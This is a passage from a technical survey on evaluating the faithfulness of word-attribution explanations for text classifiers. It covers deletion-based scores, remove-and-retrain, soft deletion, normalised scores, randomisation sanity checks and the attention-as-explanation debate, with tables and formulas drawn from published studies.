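and likewise for sufficiency. For the invented review "Slow start, but wonderful and funny", the classifier's confidence in "positive" was 0.94, and leave-one-out ranked "wonderful" first, "funny" second and "but" third. With a few more invented probabilities, the measures come out like this:

| Words marked | Confidence without them | Comprehensiveness | Confidence with only them | Sufficiency |
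|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| wonderful, funny | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| wonderful, funny, but | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.50 | | 0.01 |

The explanation does well on both. The first row shows why a single cut-off can mislead. Deleting only "wonderful" gives a comprehensiveness of just 0.08, because "funny" keeps the classifier's confidence high.

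DeYoung and colleagues scored words with gradients, with LIME and with attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each word's vector. They also ranked words at random for comparison. The results below are for long film reviews, and a higher match means closer agreement with the passages people had marked.

| Word scores | Match with human marking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
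|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME did best on the deletion tests, which are meant to measure faithfulness, while attention was the most plausible, meaning that it looked most like a human explanation. LIME beat attention on both tests in all seven datasets, and attention matched the passages people had marked better than LIME did in five. LIME has an advantage on the deletion tests, though, because its scores already come from the classifier's output after random deletions.

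### Perfect scores for meaningless fragments

When input reduction cut the question about Tesla and Astor's money to the word "did", the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The sufficiency of "did" is therefore −0.13, which is better than the 0 for a fragment that leaves the model's confidence unchanged. By this measure, a heatmap that highlights only "did" would be an excellent explanation.

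If the model's answer on seeing "did" is only a default, the score may not distinguish "did" from any other word in the question, though the score could still be called right because the model does give that answer.

*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives an example from a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. Human annotators had marked no words in the harmless comment "makes sense . have a good one" because it contained no attack. Deleting every word lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.029, since it labels an empty text "no attack" anyway. An explanation containing no words therefore gets a nearly perfect sufficiency score and a comprehensiveness score of zero.

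Comprehensiveness can be too high because confidence may fall partly because the damaged text looks strange to the classifier. Deleting words at random gives a rough estimate of this effect. On the film reviews, random deletions lowered confidence by 0.058, nearly a third of LIME's 0.187. Some of that 0.058 also comes from lost evidence, because random deletions sometimes remove a word that matters.

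The random ranking is an imperfect control because deleting random words leaves a different kind of text from deleting the marked words. A good explanation of a film review marks mostly adjectives and verbs. Deleting those leaves a string of names, articles and prepositions, which is probably less like the classifier's training data than a review with random gaps. That difference would improve the explanation's score.

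### What happens when a search optimises the score

Hase and colleagues tested how high these scores can go. They trained BERT classifiers with ten random seeds on each of six datasets and explained 500 test examples per dataset. They removed a word by hiding it from the network's attention. In tasks with a question or claim about a document, they removed words only from the document.

Besides the usual attribution methods, they tried several searches. The simplest, random search, draws about a thousand random sets of words of the required size, scores each for sufficiency or comprehensiveness, and keeps the best. Unlike a random ranking, it optimises the same measure used to evaluate it. An SNLI example has about 24 words, so at the strictest cut-off, which keeps two, there are only 276 possible pairs, and the search tries nearly all of them.

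LIME lost to random search on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons (five datasets, each with two kinds of model). The margin reached 21.5 points on SNLI (a point is 0.01 of probability), but on one dataset it was only 0.07. On comprehensiveness, LIME won seven of the ten. The sufficiency losses mean that, for most texts, a thousand random guesses are enough to find a set of words that keeps the classifier's confidence higher than LIME's words do. They do not mean that LIME's words are worse than words picked at random.

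On SNLI, the sets that random search found had an average sufficiency of −1.54 points, meaning the standard classifiers were on average slightly more confident with half or more of the words hidden than with the full text. Hase and colleagues then repeated the experiments with classifiers that had seen texts with random gaps during training. The table gives the random-search scores for both kinds of classifier, in points.

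| Dataset | Sufficiency, standard | Sufficiency, trained with gaps | Comprehensiveness, standard | Comprehensiveness, trained with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (inference) | −1.54 | 15.38 | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | −0.58 | −2.51 | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | −17.05 | −12.69 | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER (fact-checking) | −1.51 | −1.24 | 32.47 | 18.84 |
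| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | −7.42 | −5.97 | 35.29 | 22.19 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | −0.91 | 2.70 | 56.11 | 48.98 |

Comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by 24.16 points on BoolQ. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the original scores, because a search can more easily find a gap that sends a classifier's confidence to 0 or 1 when the classifier has never seen gaps. The score of their strongest method, a local search that improves a set by swapping words, also dropped by 25 points on BoolQ, so a weak search does not explain the fall.

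Comprehensiveness may also have fallen because a classifier that has to label texts with most of the words missing learns to use more of the available clues, so deleting a few of them does less damage. The classifier would then really work differently, and the earlier, higher score would have been correct for the earlier classifier. On BoolQ, sufficiency improved a little while comprehensiveness fell, which fits this explanation.

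The SNLI results do not fit the explanation that the classifier had learned to manage with any few clues. Such a classifier should lose less confidence than a standard one when given only a fragment, yet even the best fragments now left it 15.38 points less confident than the full text did. Much of the near-perfect fragment scores for the standard classifiers must therefore have come from confidence that the training data did not support. Although the change on BoolQ is larger, SNLI is better evidence that part of the original scores was an artefact.

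### Removing words and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way to separate lost evidence from unfamiliar input. They worked with images, but the procedure, known as remove-and-retrain or ROAR, is the same for text:

1. Train a classifier and score the words of every text in the training and test sets.
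2. Choose a share, say 10%, and replace the highest-scoring 10% of the words in every text with something uninformative.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training texts.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test texts.
5. Repeat with larger shares, and again with words removed at random.

The new classifier was trained on text with such gaps, so they are no longer unusual inputs. If its accuracy is low, the missing words must have carried information that the rest of the text does not. Removing the words that a good attribution method marks as important should lower accuracy faster than removing words at random. On several large image datasets, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular methods did no better than random removal. Only certain methods that combine the scores from many noisy copies of an image did better.

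Redundant words also make this test less reliable. Suppose that "wonderful" and "funny" usually occur together, and the original classifier learned to use only "wonderful". A faithful method marks "wonderful", the tester removes it everywhere, and the new classifier learns to use "funny" instead. Accuracy hardly changes, so the faithful method looks no better than a random one.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2022) addressed this in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens and Retraining* by removing words in small steps and computing new scores after each one. The tester masks the top 10% of words, trains a new classifier, uses it to score the remaining words, masks the next 10%, and so on. In the example, "funny" would get a high score in the second round and be masked, and accuracy would then fall. Madsen and colleagues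 tested four attribution methods on eight datasets, with recurrent networks and with RoBERTa, and found that a method's faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

The main objection to either version is that it tests a retrained classifier, not the one whose predictions need explaining. For example, LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the header words "Posting" and "Host". If a tester removed "Posting" from every post and retrained, the new classifier could use "Host" and remain accurate, and LIME would score poorly despite being correct. Accuracy after retraining measures how much unique information the removed words held in the dataset, but faithfulness depends on how the original model used them. The recursive version reduces the penalty for redundancy, but from the second round on, its importance scores describe the retrained classifiers rather than the original.

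Retraining also evaluates thousands of explanations at once, as Hase and colleagues point out, so it cannot assess a single heatmap. They raise a similar objection to EVAL-X, a proposal to train a separate model on partly hidden inputs and use it only for scoring, because the scores may not reflect faithfulness to the model that does the task. DeYoung and colleagues keep the original model, so it still has to process unfamiliar inputs. Training the classifier itself on texts with gaps avoids the choice between a separate model and unfamiliar inputs, but only people who can still change the classifier can do this.

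### Deleting part of a word

Ordinary deletion treats every marked word alike. If one explanation gives "wonderful" 0.9 and "funny" 0.1, and another gives them 0.5 each, both get the same comprehensiveness when the cut-off is two words. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, therefore delete part of every word, in proportion to its score. Their method sets a random selection of the numbers in each embedding $e_i$ to zero:

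$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i \odot m_i, \qquad m_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(q_i)$$

Each $m_{ij}$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists number by number. For soft sufficiency, $q_i$ is the word's score $a_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for soft comprehensiveness it is $1 - a_i$. With an embedding of 768 numbers, a word that scores 0.9 keeps about 691 of them in the sufficiency test and about 77 in the comprehensiveness test. The test uses the whole ranking, so there are no cut-offs to choose.

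Zhao and Aletras compared the soft tests with the ordinary ones by counting how often each test rates an attribution method's explanation higher than random scores for the same text. They call this share diagnosticity.

| Test | Ordinary deletion | Soft deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft deletion does better in both rows, but none of these figures is good, since random guessing would give 0.5. Ties may explain how a test can score below 0.5. Zhao and Aletras count any rise in confidence as a fall of zero, so if neither deletion lowers the classifier's confidence, both explanations get the same score and the test does not rank the real one higher. An overconfident classifier would produce many such ties. Some of the attribution methods may also have been little better than random on these models, in which case a good test should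 not rank them above random explanations.

Zhao and Aletras argue that soft deletion also keeps inputs closer to the training data, because no word is removed completely. They may be right, but they did not measure this, and an embedding with 691 of its 768 numbers set to zero does not correspond to any word either. The amount deleted also depends on the scale of the scores, so a method that gives every word a high score deletes more of the text than one that gives most words a low score.

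Later studies have nonetheless used the soft tests. *Noiser* (2025) uses them to rate attributions for large language models and adds the two scores, which hides cases where a method does well on one and badly on the other. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports both ordinary and soft scores for four BERT-style models and GPT-2, partly because earlier work had found that faithfulness measures disagree.

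Telling an explanation apart from random scores is an easy check for any faithfulness test. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, built a harder check for measures of explanations that language models write in sentences. They edited a model's stored facts to make two versions that gave the same answer for different reasons, then checked whether each of seven measures gave a higher score to the explanation that matched the version being tested. All seven often failed to beat a random baseline. These measures differ from the deletion tests for heatmaps, but the result is a reason not to trust a faithfulness measure that nobody has tested.

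### Scores that allow comparison between models

A comprehensiveness of 0.25 may be excellent for one classifier and poor for another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this in *Normalized AOPC* with two toy models that add up the contributions of four words. The words contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Both outputs are 1.0 for the full text, and both explanations are exactly right. Deleting the words one at a time, most important first, lowers the first output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75, and the second by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. The second explanation scores higher only because its model relies on fewer words.

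Interactions between words also affect the highest score a ranking can reach. In another of their examples, the words form two pairs. If either word of a pair is enough for the model, no ranking can score above 0.6. If the model needs both, the best ranking scores 0.925.

Edin and colleagues searched every possible order of deletion for short restaurant and business reviews from the website Yelp. The best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. They propose placing each score between the worst and best that any ranking could get on the same text and model:

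$$\mathrm{normalised\ score} = \frac{\mathrm{score} - \mathrm{lowest}}{\mathrm{highest} - \mathrm{lowest}}$$

For longer texts, a beam search estimates the two limits. With a narrow beam, the search took about a minute for a 100-word text and ten minutes for a 512-token text, but models trained on news articles needed a beam 200 times as wide.

Normalising the scores changed the ranking of models considerably. The rank correlation between the old and new order, where 1 means no change, was as low as 0.25 for comprehensiveness on the news articles and 0.43 for sufficiency on film reviews. The ranking of attribution methods for the same model changed much less, with correlations of at least 0.81. So a developer choosing between LIME and Integrated Gradients for one classifier can probably use the raw scores, but comparing how easy different classifiers are to explain requires the normalised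 ones.

Edin and colleagues list eleven studies whose comparisons between models may mislead, including one by Hase and colleagues. The criticism applies less strongly to the random-search results. A search for the best score already estimates the upper limit, and this limit changed after training with gaps. Normalising would put both models near 1 and hide the change.

Carton and colleagues had earlier suggested a cheaper correction that uses the classifier's output on an empty text, $f(\varnothing)$. Their normalised comprehensiveness is

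$$\frac{\max\bigl(0,\; f(x) - f(x_{-R})\bigr)}{\max\bigl(0,\; f(x) - f(\varnothing)\bigr)}$$

They use the same denominator to correct sufficiency. In the Wikipedia data, the human explanations for harmless comments had looked highly sufficient, but after the correction they were barely more informative than an empty explanation. In FEVER, deleting the human evidence had seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones, but the correction removed most of that difference.

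The correction becomes unstable for the classifiers that need it most, those that stay confident on an empty text. If confidence is 0.97 on the full text and 0.95 on an empty one, the denominator is 0.02, so a fall of 0.01 counts as half of the text's contribution. Both forms of normalising also find their limits by running the classifier on more damaged texts, which are still unfamiliar to it.

### How often the tests disagree

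Comprehensiveness and sufficiency correspond to two everyday meanings of "important". A word can be important because the prediction would change without it, or because the prediction would stay the same as long as the word is there. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a hate-speech detector and the sentence "I hate women". A good detector should need the word "women" to flag this sentence, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech. But the word should not be enough on its own, or the detector would flag every sentence that mentions women.

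One method gives each word separate scores for how necessary and how sufficient it is for the label. To estimate necessity, it replaces the word, sometimes along with others, and counts how often the label changes. To estimate sufficiency, it keeps the word and replaces others. A language model trained on inoffensive text generates the replacements, so the altered sentences are mostly fluent. The two scores help identify different faults. A detector that treats "women" as sufficient will probably flag harmless sentences about women, and one that does not treat it as necessary will probably flag insults aimed at objects.

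In DeYoung and colleagues' tables, which cover three attribution methods on seven datasets, comprehensiveness and sufficiency favour the same method in 16 of the 21 pairwise comparisons and opposite methods in the other five. All five conflicts are between attention and gradients, and in those cases their sufficiency scores differ by at most 0.015. The two tests agree on the best method for every dataset. The conflicts are larger in Hase and colleagues' results. On SNLI with standard models, LIME beats one of the search methods by 9 points on comprehensiveness but loses to it by 13 on sufficiency.

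*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that such reversals can occur even for a simple, well-behaved model, though it does not measure how common they are. Its example has four inputs, which can be thought of as words, and compares three explanations. It uses the usual two tests and a third, infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that the word scores predict for a deletion and the change that actually occurs. The table shows the results on a probability scale.

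| Explanation | Two highest-scoring words | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| B | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| C | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Each test ranks a different explanation first. The scores in explanation A are exactly the leave-one-out scores, and infidelity in this example deletes one word at a time, so A is bound to rank first on infidelity. A ranks last on the other two tests because they delete or keep two words together and the words interact. The choice of test can therefore determine which attribution method ranks first.

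The paper argues that no test is the correct one in general, because the same heatmap shading could mean that the prediction depends on the shaded words, that those words are enough for it, or that the scores predict the effect of each deletion. It sorts eight existing tests by these meanings and proposes that anyone who reports a test should state and justify three choices: which altered inputs the test uses, what counts as a good response to them, and how the test combines the results.

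Its case study concerns American lenders, who must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. In an invented example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. The notice is a poor one if its purpose is to help applicants find errors in their records, even though the Shapley values are correct.

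The paper sensibly explains why the tests disagree, but it does not recommend one. For the lenders, it gives good reasons for comparing applicants with people who were only just approved, but leaves open how to treat joint effects. It also sets aside the problem of unfamiliar inputs, so a tester could justify all three choices and still get a score that reflects the classifier's erratic response to text with words deleted.

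### Reading a score

A high comprehensiveness score shows only that removing the marked words in a given way lowers this model's confidence by a given amount. To claim that the explanation marked the right words, one must also show that removing them lowers confidence clearly more than removing the same number of random words. Unless the classifier has learned to handle text with words removed, the score cannot show whether it learned to treat the marked words as evidence.

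Low comprehensiveness is harder to interpret. The explanation may have missed the important words, other words may have made up for the deleted ones, or the classifier may return the same label whatever it reads. Searching for the best achievable score helps separate these cases. For 500 short film reviews, Hase and colleagues tried every possible set of words and found a maximum comprehensiveness of 56.29 points for their standard classifiers. LIME's score of 52.42 was therefore close to the best any explanation could get, although it looks middling on its own.

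A good sufficiency score means little unless we also know the model's confidence on a blank text. For example, a model's confidence might be 0.94 on a full review and 0.93 on just two of its words. Those words are informative if the confidence on a blank text is 0.50, but nearly worthless if it is 0.92. A poor score may reflect a flaw in the model more than one in the explanation. In an example from Carton and colleagues, a man sits on a couch in the premise and is lying down in the hypothesis. When RoBERTa was given only the words people had marked, its confidence in its original label fell by 0.998. Carton and colleagues blame the classifier, which had apparently not learned that sitting rules out lying down.

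## Comparing explanations across retrained, untrained and randomised models

Deletion tests remove words from the text. Another group of tests changes the classifier instead, then compares the two classifiers' heatmaps of the same sentence. These tests are based on the expectations that a classifier's heatmaps should change if it loses what it learned in training, and that two classifiers' heatmaps should agree if they behave alike.

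Sarpong and Commey list a strict form of the second expectation, called implementation invariance, among the axioms for attribution methods. Two models that return the same output for every input must receive the same scores, even if their networks differ internally.

### Randomised image classifiers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the randomisation tests for images. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared each new heatmap with the original. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a normally trained network. They illustrate the second test with CT scans. If an explanation stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at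 random, it does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a classifier. Someone who sees an outlined bird could easily take the outline as evidence that the network recognised the bird.

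For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on whether the comparison kept the signs of the scores. When it did, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The heatmaps stayed similar when only absolute values were compared, and the bird in the picture remained visible. This is because both methods multiply a gradient by the input, and multiplying a picture by random numbers gives a noisy copy of it.

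### Retrained and untrained text classifiers

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) tested both expectations on text in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. The four datasets were financial headlines with three sentiment labels, single sentences from film reviews (SST-2), full film reviews (IMDB), and biographies labelled with one of 28 professions. They trained classifiers on four pretrained encoders, BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller "distilled" version of each, giving 16 combinations of dataset and encoder. Each classifier had two new layers on top of its encoder.

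For every combination, the researchers compared three classifiers. Two were trained the same way but started from different random numbers in the two new layers, and agreed on the label for 88% to 98% of test texts. The third, which the researchers call untrained, was a copy of the first with fresh random numbers in those layers.

The four attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the input), Integrated Gradients and SHAP. To compare two heatmaps, Zafar and colleagues took the top 25% of tokens from each, $A$ and $B$, and calculated the Jaccard similarity on a scale from 0 to 100:

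$$J = 100 \cdot \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

In a text of twenty tokens, each heatmap marks five. Two heatmaps have a similarity of 67 if they share four of the five tokens, 43 if they share three, and 25 if they share two. If both selections were random, a given token would be in both with probability 1/16 and in at least one with probability 7/16. The chance level is the ratio of these probabilities as a percentage, about 14.

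| Method | Two trainings | Trained and untrained | Combinations where the two figures are within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 68 | 69 | 14 of 16 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 | 12 of 16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 | 7 of 16 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 | 0 of 16 |

All the figures are well above chance, so the heatmaps are far from arbitrary. But for plain gradients, replacing the trained layers with random ones changed the heatmap no more than retraining the classifier did. In one headline about a fall in Nokia's share price, the trained and untrained classifiers both predicted "negative", and plain gradients marked the same eight tokens for both. These included "down" but also "friday", "euros", a comma and a full stop.

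Individual texts also differ widely from the average of 68. One review describes a movie as "at heart" a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" and adds that its subtler touches serve as "coloring rather than substance". Both trained classifiers called it positive. For the first, plain gradients marked "substance", "rather", "at", "yarn", "coloring" and "movie". For the second, they marked "heart", "suspense", "at", "yarn" and two pieces of "deftly". The similarity between the two heatmaps was only 20, and only the second looks like a reason for a positive label. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) reports a similar problem with speech classifiers, whose attributions generally agreed poorly between training runs although the classifiers agreed on the vast majority of inputs.

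### Why only SHAP separates the two cases

In 15 of the 16 combinations, SHAP's similarity with the untrained classifier was at least 25 points lower than its similarity between two trainings. The exception was RoBERTa on full film reviews, where the untrained classifier returned nearly the same label regardless of the input.

Much of the contrast with the other methods probably comes from how Zafar and colleagues turned gradients into word scores. A gradient is a list of numbers for each token, and they used the length of that list, which is never negative. Let $v$ be the gradient of the output with respect to the encoder's vector for the text, and let the matrix $J_i$ describe how that vector responds to changes in token $i$'s embedding. The score is then

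$$\phi_i = \lVert J_i^{\top} v \rVert$$

New random layers change $v$ but leave $J_i$ unchanged. If a token moves the encoder's vector strongly in most directions, its score will be high whichever direction the top layers are most sensitive to. SHAP scores, however, have a sign, so a word that raises the probability of "positive" in the trained classifier may lower it in the untrained one and so drop out of the top quarter.

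The untrained classifiers' accuracy supports this explanation. On the two film-review datasets, where guessing would be right about half the time, five of the eight untrained classifiers scored between 20% and 30%, and one scored 80%. With two labels, a classifier that scores 20% would score 80% if its labels were swapped. The encoders' vectors therefore already separated positive from negative reviews, but the random layers mostly assigned the labels the wrong way round. The same words matter in such a classifier, but they support the opposite label.

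Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) checked this more directly in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. They randomised a BERT film-review classifier from the top layer down and explained it with Integrated Gradients, but added up the signed numbers for each token instead of taking the length. The similarity to the original heatmap fell to around zero as soon as the top layer was random. They used only about ten texts, so the evidence is thin, but it suggests that discarding the signs accounts for much of the similarity of 50 in the table.

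Signed scores are more likely to pass the randomisation test, but they can do worse than a random order on a deletion test. Zafar and colleagues also measured the share of tokens they had to remove, most important first, before the label changed. For BERT on full film reviews, this share was 39% when Integrated Gradients used lengths, 74% when it used signed scores, and 58% when tokens were removed in random order.

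### What the untrained classifier still knows

The untrained classifier had random weights only in its top two layers. Its encoder kept everything from pretraining and apparently also any adjustments that training had made to the encoder's last two layers, because the untrained classifier began as a copy of the trained one. Zafar and colleagues leave randomising the encoder to future work.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, explain why randomising only a network's later layers should not be expected to change a heatmap completely. The network computes $g(h(x))$, where $h$ is the unchanged layers and $g$ is the randomised ones. If $h$ does not respond to some part of the input, $g(h(x))$ cannot respond to it either, whatever $g$ is. A faithful explanation must therefore give that part a low score before and after randomisation.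 When they kept the first twelve layers of an image classifier and randomised the rest, features such as a lake surface and grass stayed unimportant.

Strong signals also tend to survive when the layers above them are randomised. Binder and colleagues compare two equally sized groups of units in the last intact layer. They prove that if one group is at least five times as active as the other, the less active group has at most about a 6% chance of making the larger positive contribution to a unit in a randomised layer above. Their experiments are on images, but the argument about unresponsive features applies to any network. Some of the overlap between explanations of trained and untrained text classifiers is therefore correct, since both classifiers contain the same encoder.

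The biographies are also weak evidence, because probably only a small fraction of the texts could be compared. Zafar and colleagues explained 1,000 texts per dataset but compared explanations only when both classifiers gave a text the same label, and the untrained classifiers were right about 1% to 3% of the time on the biographies.

They report a second failure that seems less serious. With the untrained BERT classifier for SST-2, removing tokens in SHAP's order changed the label after 26% of tokens on average, compared with 49% for a random order. They had expected no such advantage with an untrained model. But an untrained classifier still computes its output from the text, and a faithful explanation should find the words that change that output. The result does show that a good deletion score is no evidence that the classifier has learned anything sensible, so their advice to run deletion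 tests on an untrained model for comparison is sound.

### When two trainings give different reasons

A similarity of 65 between two trainings does not violate implementation invariance, because the axiom applies only to classifiers that give the same output for every input, and these two merely agree on most labels for intact texts. Exact SHAP scores depend only on the classifier's outputs for versions of the text with words replaced. Apart from sampling error, a difference in SHAP scores therefore means that the two classifiers respond differently to those altered versions.

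Both heatmaps can then be faithful, each to its own classifier. If "wonderful" and "funny" usually occur together, one classifier may have learned to rely on "wonderful" and the other on "funny". Zafar and colleagues name such redundancy as a possible cause, along with the tendency of classifiers to stay confident after most of the words are removed. Because of that tendency, two models can agree on the label but respond differently to the remaining words.

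Even if every explanation is faithful to the model, a bank that retrains its classifier every month could give the same applicant the same decision with different reasons each time. The reasons would describe the current version of the classifier, so the applicant could not treat them as stable facts about the application. A developer can measure this instability by training the classifier several times and comparing the heatmaps, without having to judge what a correct explanation would look like.

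### The dispute over attention weights

A related dispute concerns attention. An attention layer assigns each word's vector a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and passes the weighted sum to the last layer. Researchers often displayed these weights directly as a heatmap, but different weights can produce the same prediction even within one trained network.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, examined recurrent networks with an attention layer on classification, inference and question-answering tasks. They first measured the rank correlation between attention weights and two other measures of word importance, gradients and leave-one-out. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out. In a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation with gradients was between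 0.48 and 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent layers cause the difference. Those layers mix information from the other words into each word's vector, so the attention weight at one position does not apply to one word alone.

They then kept the rest of the network fixed and searched, text by text, for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the classifier's output by no more than 0.01. In a negative review containing "what a waste of time", the original weights highlighted "waste" and the new ones highlighted "was". The output was 0.01 both times. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output for this review by a median of only 0.006. Attention mattered more in hospital notes about patients with diabetes, probably because the label depends on a few words.

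Saturation makes the 0.01 limit easier to meet than it sounds, so some of the substitute weights may have removed a good deal of evidence while staying within the limit.

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that the search set the attention weights freely, whereas a trained network computes them. There may be no network that would produce the substitute weights across a whole dataset. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks that choose between two labels.

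The first test gave all words equal attention weight. The F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by less than 0.01 on two news datasets, so attention contributes too little there for those datasets to be useful test cases. On the diabetes dataset it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The second test trained each network with eight random seeds to measure how much attention normally varies. Attention varied little on SST, but it varied so much on notes without a diabetes diagnosis that the substitute attention weights found earlier for those notes became less surprising.

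The third test trained a complete second network, $a$, to match the outputs $\hat y_b$ of the original network $b$ while moving its attention weights $\alpha_a$ away from the original $\alpha_b$. For each text the loss was

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term measures the difference between the outputs, the second measures the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Such networks existed for all four remaining datasets. Their F1 scores were close to the original's, but their weights differed from the original's by 0.41 to 0.51 on a measure whose maximum is about 0.69. Attention can therefore change without much change in the outputs, though less easily than the separate searches for each text had suggested.

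The fourth test held the weights fixed and used them to guide a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simpler network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
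| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were better guides than equal weights on every dataset, while the substitutes were worse than equal weights on both film datasets. Trained attention therefore contains information about which words are useful for the task. This does not show that the original network relied on those words, because a list of informative words would help the simpler network whatever the list's source. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the opposing argument also has a gap, because researchers cannot tell whether very different weights are a trick or a second valid explanation unless they know which explanations are plausible for the dataset.

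The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that an attention heatmap from a recurrent classifier does not identify the words responsible for its prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the first study's correlation results convincing, but also showed that the weights are not arbitrary and that whether they can be replaced depends on the dataset. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) supports the last point, reporting that training a second network to produce different attention weights failed on question answering and inference.

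### What failing and passing prove

A method can fail a randomisation test because of the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained and a random network may both correctly highlight it. They built tasks in which only one of several parts of the image was relevant. In one task, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for the random network but only the relevant object for the trained one. The method passed on these tasks, so its failure in 2018 did not prove that it always ignores the model.

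The failure is still informative for anyone using the heatmap, because a heatmap that would look the same without training is not evidence of what the classifier learned, whether the cause is the method, the task or a partly intact network. The punctuation and the weekday in the Nokia headline are an example.

Passing a randomisation test is much weaker evidence than failing one, because random explanations also pass. Binder and colleagues prove that random heatmaps get close to the best possible score when the test rewards dissimilarity. On the scale that Zafar and colleagues used, random word scores would have a similarity of about 14 between trained and untrained models, which would count as better than SHAP's 29 because lower similarity is better. In experiments on images, guided backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on the randomisation test but better at finding regions that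 lower the model's confidence when blurred. Binder and colleagues therefore recommend using randomisation only as a pass-or-fail check, and never to rank the methods that pass.

Researchers now apply the same check to other kinds of explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which several techniques produced convincing explanations of random networks. One technique uses a sparse autoencoder to split a language model's internal vectors into separate features, which another model then describes in words. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that these descriptions can score well even when the language model is random. High scores are therefore weaker evidence that the features are meaningful, though sparse autoencoders may still find something in trained models that they do not find in random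 ones.

Also requiring explanations to agree between trainings would exclude noise, whose similarity would be about 14 there too. But a method could pass both tests and still be seriously wrong. If someone reversed the sign of every SHAP score, the heatmap would highlight the words that count most against the prediction, yet it would probably still agree between trainings and change when the top layers were randomised. To catch that mistake, a tester needs a classifier already known to rely on particular words, for example because the tester planted a cue in its training data.

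## Testing explanations against a cue the model is known to use

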